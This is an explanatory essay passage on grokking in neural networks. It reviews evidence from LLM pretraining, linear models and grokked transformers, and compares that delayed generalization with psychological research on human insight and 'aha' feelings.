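There are reasons to expect little grokking in the language models behind chatbots, although popular accounts often extend the story to them. These models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, usually seeing each document about once. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking can't happen with unlimited data, because training and test loss then fall together. Varma and colleagues add that the sharp transition in modular arithmetic depends on having no circuits between the fast, inefficient ones and the slow, efficient ones. They expect language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds.

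In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. They found no point at which the model as a whole switched from memorizing to generalizing. But they also matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and found that performance on the questions improved well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay varied between groups.

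The evidence for these local delays is shaky. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when the model's loss on it becomes low and stays low, which can happen before the model has trained on that text. They acknowledge that earlier studies might call this generalization. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so the grouping itself partly causes the steep rise at that point.

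*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) also objects that Li and colleagues gave each version of the model some extra training before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone.

Muckatira and colleagues looked for delayed generalization in much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. To imitate a training set and a test set, they separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase didn't. In 2,000-step runs of their main 60-million-weight model, accuracy usually reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps earlier on phrases that were in the training text than on phrases that weren't.

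That result covers five of the benchmark's 67 kinds of grammar. Muckatira and colleagues left out the kinds that the models learned too early or too late to show a delay, and one suitable kind that showed no delay. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the lags, so group size doesn't explain them. Word frequency might explain them, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner. A model that has never seen "this sketch" has still seen "this" before many other singular nouns, so the grammar being tested is familiar.

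Muckatira and colleagues call their finding an analogue of grokking and contrast it with the long gap in the original experiments. The models' overall training loss fell smoothly, while they improved on different kinds of grammar at different times.

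## Whether the jump shows understanding or resembles human insight

Much simpler models produce the same kind of late-generalization curve, even though they have almost nothing to grasp. This weakens the argument that because memorization alone can't fill in the blank cells, a network that starts filling them in must have grasped the rule.

### A weighted sum that groks

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports late generalization in one of the simplest models that can learn. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. The model also computes a weighted sum, and training moves its weights towards the correct ones. It has no middle layer and no separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing.

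The outputs are ordinary numbers, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. Levi and colleagues count an answer as right if its squared error is below a threshold ε. With many examples, accuracy then depends only on the loss L:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

The error function, erf, is standard in probability theory. Here it gives the chance that a random error drawn from a bell curve falls within the threshold.

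| Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000ε | 0.8% |
| 100ε | 8% |
| 10ε | 25% |
| ε | 68% |
| ε/4 | 95% |

When a model's loss falls from 10,000ε to 100ε, it has dropped by 99%, but the model still gets 92% of the answers wrong. Most of the visible improvement comes as the loss passes the threshold ε, although nothing special happens to the model at that point. With a different ε, the jump would have appeared at a different time.

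The training loss passes the threshold first. Suppose each input has 900 numbers and there are 1,000 training examples. Some combinations of the 900 numbers will hardly vary across those examples. If the model has the wrong weights for such a combination, it costs almost nothing in training, so training corrects it slowly, but it costs the full amount on new examples. Late in training the two losses shrink at the same rate, with the test loss stuck at 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss, where r is the number of input dimensions per training example. The delay is the time the loss takes to fall by that factor. For step size η, this is approximately

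log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With a step size of 0.01 and r = 0.1, the test loss is about twice the training loss and the delay is about 41 steps. With r = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss and the delay is about 56,000 steps.

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their linear model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". They are right about that model, where test loss falls from the start, but the accuracy threshold can't explain the original experiments. Test loss stayed flat for thousands of epochs in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, and it rose for most of the plateau in the best-known OpenAI run. Those networks improved late in both loss and accuracy.

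### Delays without a threshold

A late fall in the test loss doesn't establish understanding either. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay, can reach a small training error early, still have a large test error long afterwards, and eventually reach a small test error too.

In the simplest case, the correct output is zero for every input. The model starts with random weights and soon outputs almost exactly zero on the training examples. But it has more weights than examples, so some combinations of weights have no effect on the training outputs. Only weight decay shrinks these combinations, multiplying them at each step by 1 minus the product of the step size and the weight decay. If that product is 0.00001, they take about 69,000 steps to halve. The model gives meaningless answers to new inputs until they have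 shrunk enough. Reducing the weight decay can make this delay arbitrarily long. The model meets the usual definition of grokking, although all it has learned is to output zero.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay in accuracy itself, which doesn't depend on choosing an error threshold. Their model sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary, which has a direction and an offset. Late in training, the points nearest the boundary have the most influence. If most of them belong to one class, they push the offset the wrong way. The offset matters less as the other weights grow, but they grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so recovery is very slow.

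The model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) comes closer to what people mean by understanding. One input feature determines the answer and hundreds of others are noise. The model first uses the noise to fit its training examples and only slowly learns to rely on the informative feature. But when there are nearly as many noise features as examples, the informative feature can have almost its full weight while test accuracy is still below 95%, because the leftover weight on the noise causes errors. The model can therefore learn to rely on the right feature at a different time from when its test accuracy rises, and the accuracy curve shows only when accuracy rises.

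So the curve can't settle whether a network understands. One has to look inside it or give it a harder test.

### How far the rule carries

"Understanding" has several meanings. In a functional sense, someone understands a rule if they can use it correctly on cases they haven't seen. In a more demanding sense, they must be able to apply it in unfamiliar settings, connect it with other things they know, or explain why it works. Some people would also require a conscious experience of grasping it.

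The transformers that learned modular addition arguably understand it in the functional sense, because they calculate sums using rotations rather than looking up stored answers. But their method is narrow. The network has input symbols for the numbers 0 to 112 and none for changing the modulus, so it can't be asked for 7 + 8 on a twelve-hour clock. Nothing in its training connects addition with counting or subtraction.

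Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested how broadly a grokked rule generalizes. They trained transformers on made-up basic facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on derived facts that each follow from two basic ones, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The training set held every basic fact but only some of the derived ones. For 5% of the basic facts, it included no derived facts that used them.

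After about 14,000 steps the network had fitted the training set, but its accuracy on derived facts missing from that set had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. The improvement was limited to combinations of facts that the network had already seen in other combinations. Its accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

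They then tried a task in which the network had to compare two things, such as two people's ages to work out who is younger. The network again generalized late, but this time it also succeeded with facts it had never seen in any comparison.

Wang and colleagues found out why by tracing which internal signals affected the answer. To combine two facts, the network looks up the first ("Barack's wife is Michelle") in its lower layers and the second ("Michelle was born in 1964") in its upper layers. Any fact used in the second step must therefore also be stored in the upper layers, but nothing in training leads the network to store a fact there if it never appears in that step. To compare two ages, the network looks up both at once in its lower layers, so one copy of each is enough. When the researchers let layers share weights, performance on the set-aside facts improved.

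A person who could work out when Barack's wife was born, but failed completely on a new couple despite knowing both facts, would not seem to understand how "wife" and "born in" relate. The comparison network, however, did impressively on a harder version of its task, in which Wang and colleagues withheld some items' values and gave it only comparisons between those items and others. It compared pairs of items whose values were withheld with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. The network had come to represent most of the withheld values internally.

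This network clearly learned something general. The composition network also grokked, but its rule failed on facts the network had already memorized. The rules that networks learn by grokking can therefore differ greatly in how broadly they apply, and how much understanding to credit a network with depends more on that breadth than on how late it learned the rule.

### What people report before an insight

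Psychologists have studied sudden solutions by asking people how close they feel to an answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave students school algebra and classic insight puzzles. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake after 60 days, and students had to work out when they covered half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students rated how close they felt to the solution on a scale from "cold" to "hot".

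In the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually for algebra problems but rose little for insight puzzles until the students found the answer. The students could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which puzzles. Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining a problem as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's ratings stay flat and then jump.

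Later results are mixed. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) found the expected difference between riddles that people solved with and without an "aha" experience. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016), 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. Solutions they attributed to insight were more often correct, but the ratings leading up to those solutions looked no different.

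A network gives no ratings, so by Metcalfe and Wiebe's definition it can't have an insight. The nearest substitute is a progress measure such as restricted loss, and its gradual improvement during the plateau looks more like the algebra ratings than the puzzle ratings. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the students were rating a feeling, and their brains could have been making progress they didn't feel.

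### Progress before awareness

*Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving* (Öllinger and von Müller, 2017) describes a 1990 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues looked for such progress. Participants saw up to 15 clue words, one at a time, and had to find a word associated with all of them. One list began with "times", "inch", "deal", "peg", "head" and "foot", and the answer was "square". People needed about ten clues on average. Their wrong guesses tended to get closer in meaning to the answer, so they seemed to be approaching it before they knew what it was. Bowers and colleagues proposed that associations build up unconsciously until one is strong enough to enter awareness as a hunch.

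The most promising similarity between grokking and insight is that, in both, a gradual change the observer can't see may end in an abrupt change that they can.

The human half of the comparison is less secure. Öllinger and von Müller object that ten very different clues would bring to mind a mass of unrelated words, so something must also narrow the search, and the theory doesn't explain what. Each clue also gives people new information, which could explain why their guesses improve, whereas a grokking network only gets the same examples again. Psychologists also disagree about whether insight builds up at all. According to the review *Intuition and Insight* (2016), researchers who study intuition mostly think it does, while those who study insight tend to think that people first misread the problem and have to abandon that reading. The second view also has a loose parallel in grokking, since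 memorized answers interfere with the circuit until cleanup removes them.

### The feeling of being right

An "aha" feeling can mislead people, because a feeling prompted by one thing can make another seem true. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues showed people factual claims together with anagrams to solve. Solving an anagram made people rate the claim as truer, even when it was false. A follow-up with 3,000 participants, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), found the same effect for general beliefs such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In a second experiment, the effect appeared only when the belief and the "aha" came at the same moment. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that feelings of insight do usually accompany correct ideas.

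Grokking has no equivalent of a false insight, because researchers use the word only when a network gets unseen examples right. People call a moment an "aha" because of how it feels, even if the idea turns out to be wrong. Calling grokking an "aha moment" therefore suggests an experience for which there is no evidence, and leaves out the accuracy on unseen examples that researchers measured.

The timing of confidence also differs. People feel certain when they find the solution. In the best-known OpenAI run, validation loss rose during the plateau, which suggests that the network gave increasingly high probabilities to wrong answers until just before it began to improve.

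Grokking also differs from human insight in scale. A person solving the lily puzzle sees the answer to one problem within seconds, whereas grokking changes how a network answers thousands of problems over thousands of weight updates. A closer human counterpart would be learning to multiply over a school term, which people wouldn't usually call an "aha moment".

Language models sometimes write that they are having an "aha moment", which is a different phenomenon from grokking. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that an early version of its reasoning model R1 had stopped partway through an algebra problem, written that it was having an "aha moment" and gone back over its work. This happened within a single answer, whereas grokking is a delay during training between fitting the training set and generalizing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that the model DeepSeek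 started from wrote such remarks before the training that had supposedly produced them. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of approach partway through an answer were rare and seldom made it more accurate.

### The best case for the analogy

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared people and networks on the same task. Ninety-nine people watched clouds of moving dots and pressed one of two keys depending on the direction of movement, which was often hard to see. The dots were also orange or purple. At first the colour was unrelated to the right answer, but partway through it began to predict it, and participants weren't told about the change.

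Some people never noticed that the colour had become useful, while others suddenly started getting even the hardest trials right. Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if it was steeper than any change in a control group for whom the colour never became useful. By this test, 49 people switched suddenly, after an average of 130 trials, and 39 of them later reported using the colour.

The researchers then trained 99 tiny networks on a simplified version of the task. Each network had one input for movement and one for colour, and multiplied each input by a weight and by a second number called a gate. Training pushed the gates towards zero unless they were useful, and added a little random noise to every update. Forty-six of the networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials. The networks used one gradual learning rule throughout, with no special mechanism for insight.

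The switch is abrupt because the network multiplies the colour weight by the colour gate. While the gate is close to zero, even a large weight has no visible effect. Once the colour becomes useful, the weight and the gate each make the other grow faster, so growth starts slowly and then speeds up. In the networks that later switched, training was already pushing harder on the colour gate within five trials of the rule change, long before their answers improved.

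Löwe and colleagues also describe these networks as having "silent knowledge" of colour, because their colour weights were already larger than the others' before the rule changed. "Knowledge" seems generous, since colour predicted nothing at that point and the larger weights came from accumulated random noise. Even so, when the researchers gave a new set of networks the larger weights from the start, the share that switched suddenly rose from 46% to 71%.

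The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had adjusted the networks to perform as well as the people before the rule change and to learn at about the same speed. The number of sudden switches also depended heavily on the noise, rising from none of the networks without noise to all of them with enough. The experiment does establish that gradual learning can produce behaviour that looks like human insight, including long and unpredictable delays and the failure of some learners to switch at all. Löwe and colleagues limit the claim to behaviour, and write that present-day machines can't have "aha-moments" because they lack awareness of their own thinking.

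Their networks weren't grokking, either, because they had no fixed training set to memorize and the delay began with a change in the task. The full resemblance to people also depended on L1 regularization, a penalty that pushes small values to zero. With L2 regularization, which is much closer to the weight decay used in most grokking experiments, the networks still improved abruptly, but they no longer varied as people do in whether and when they switched.
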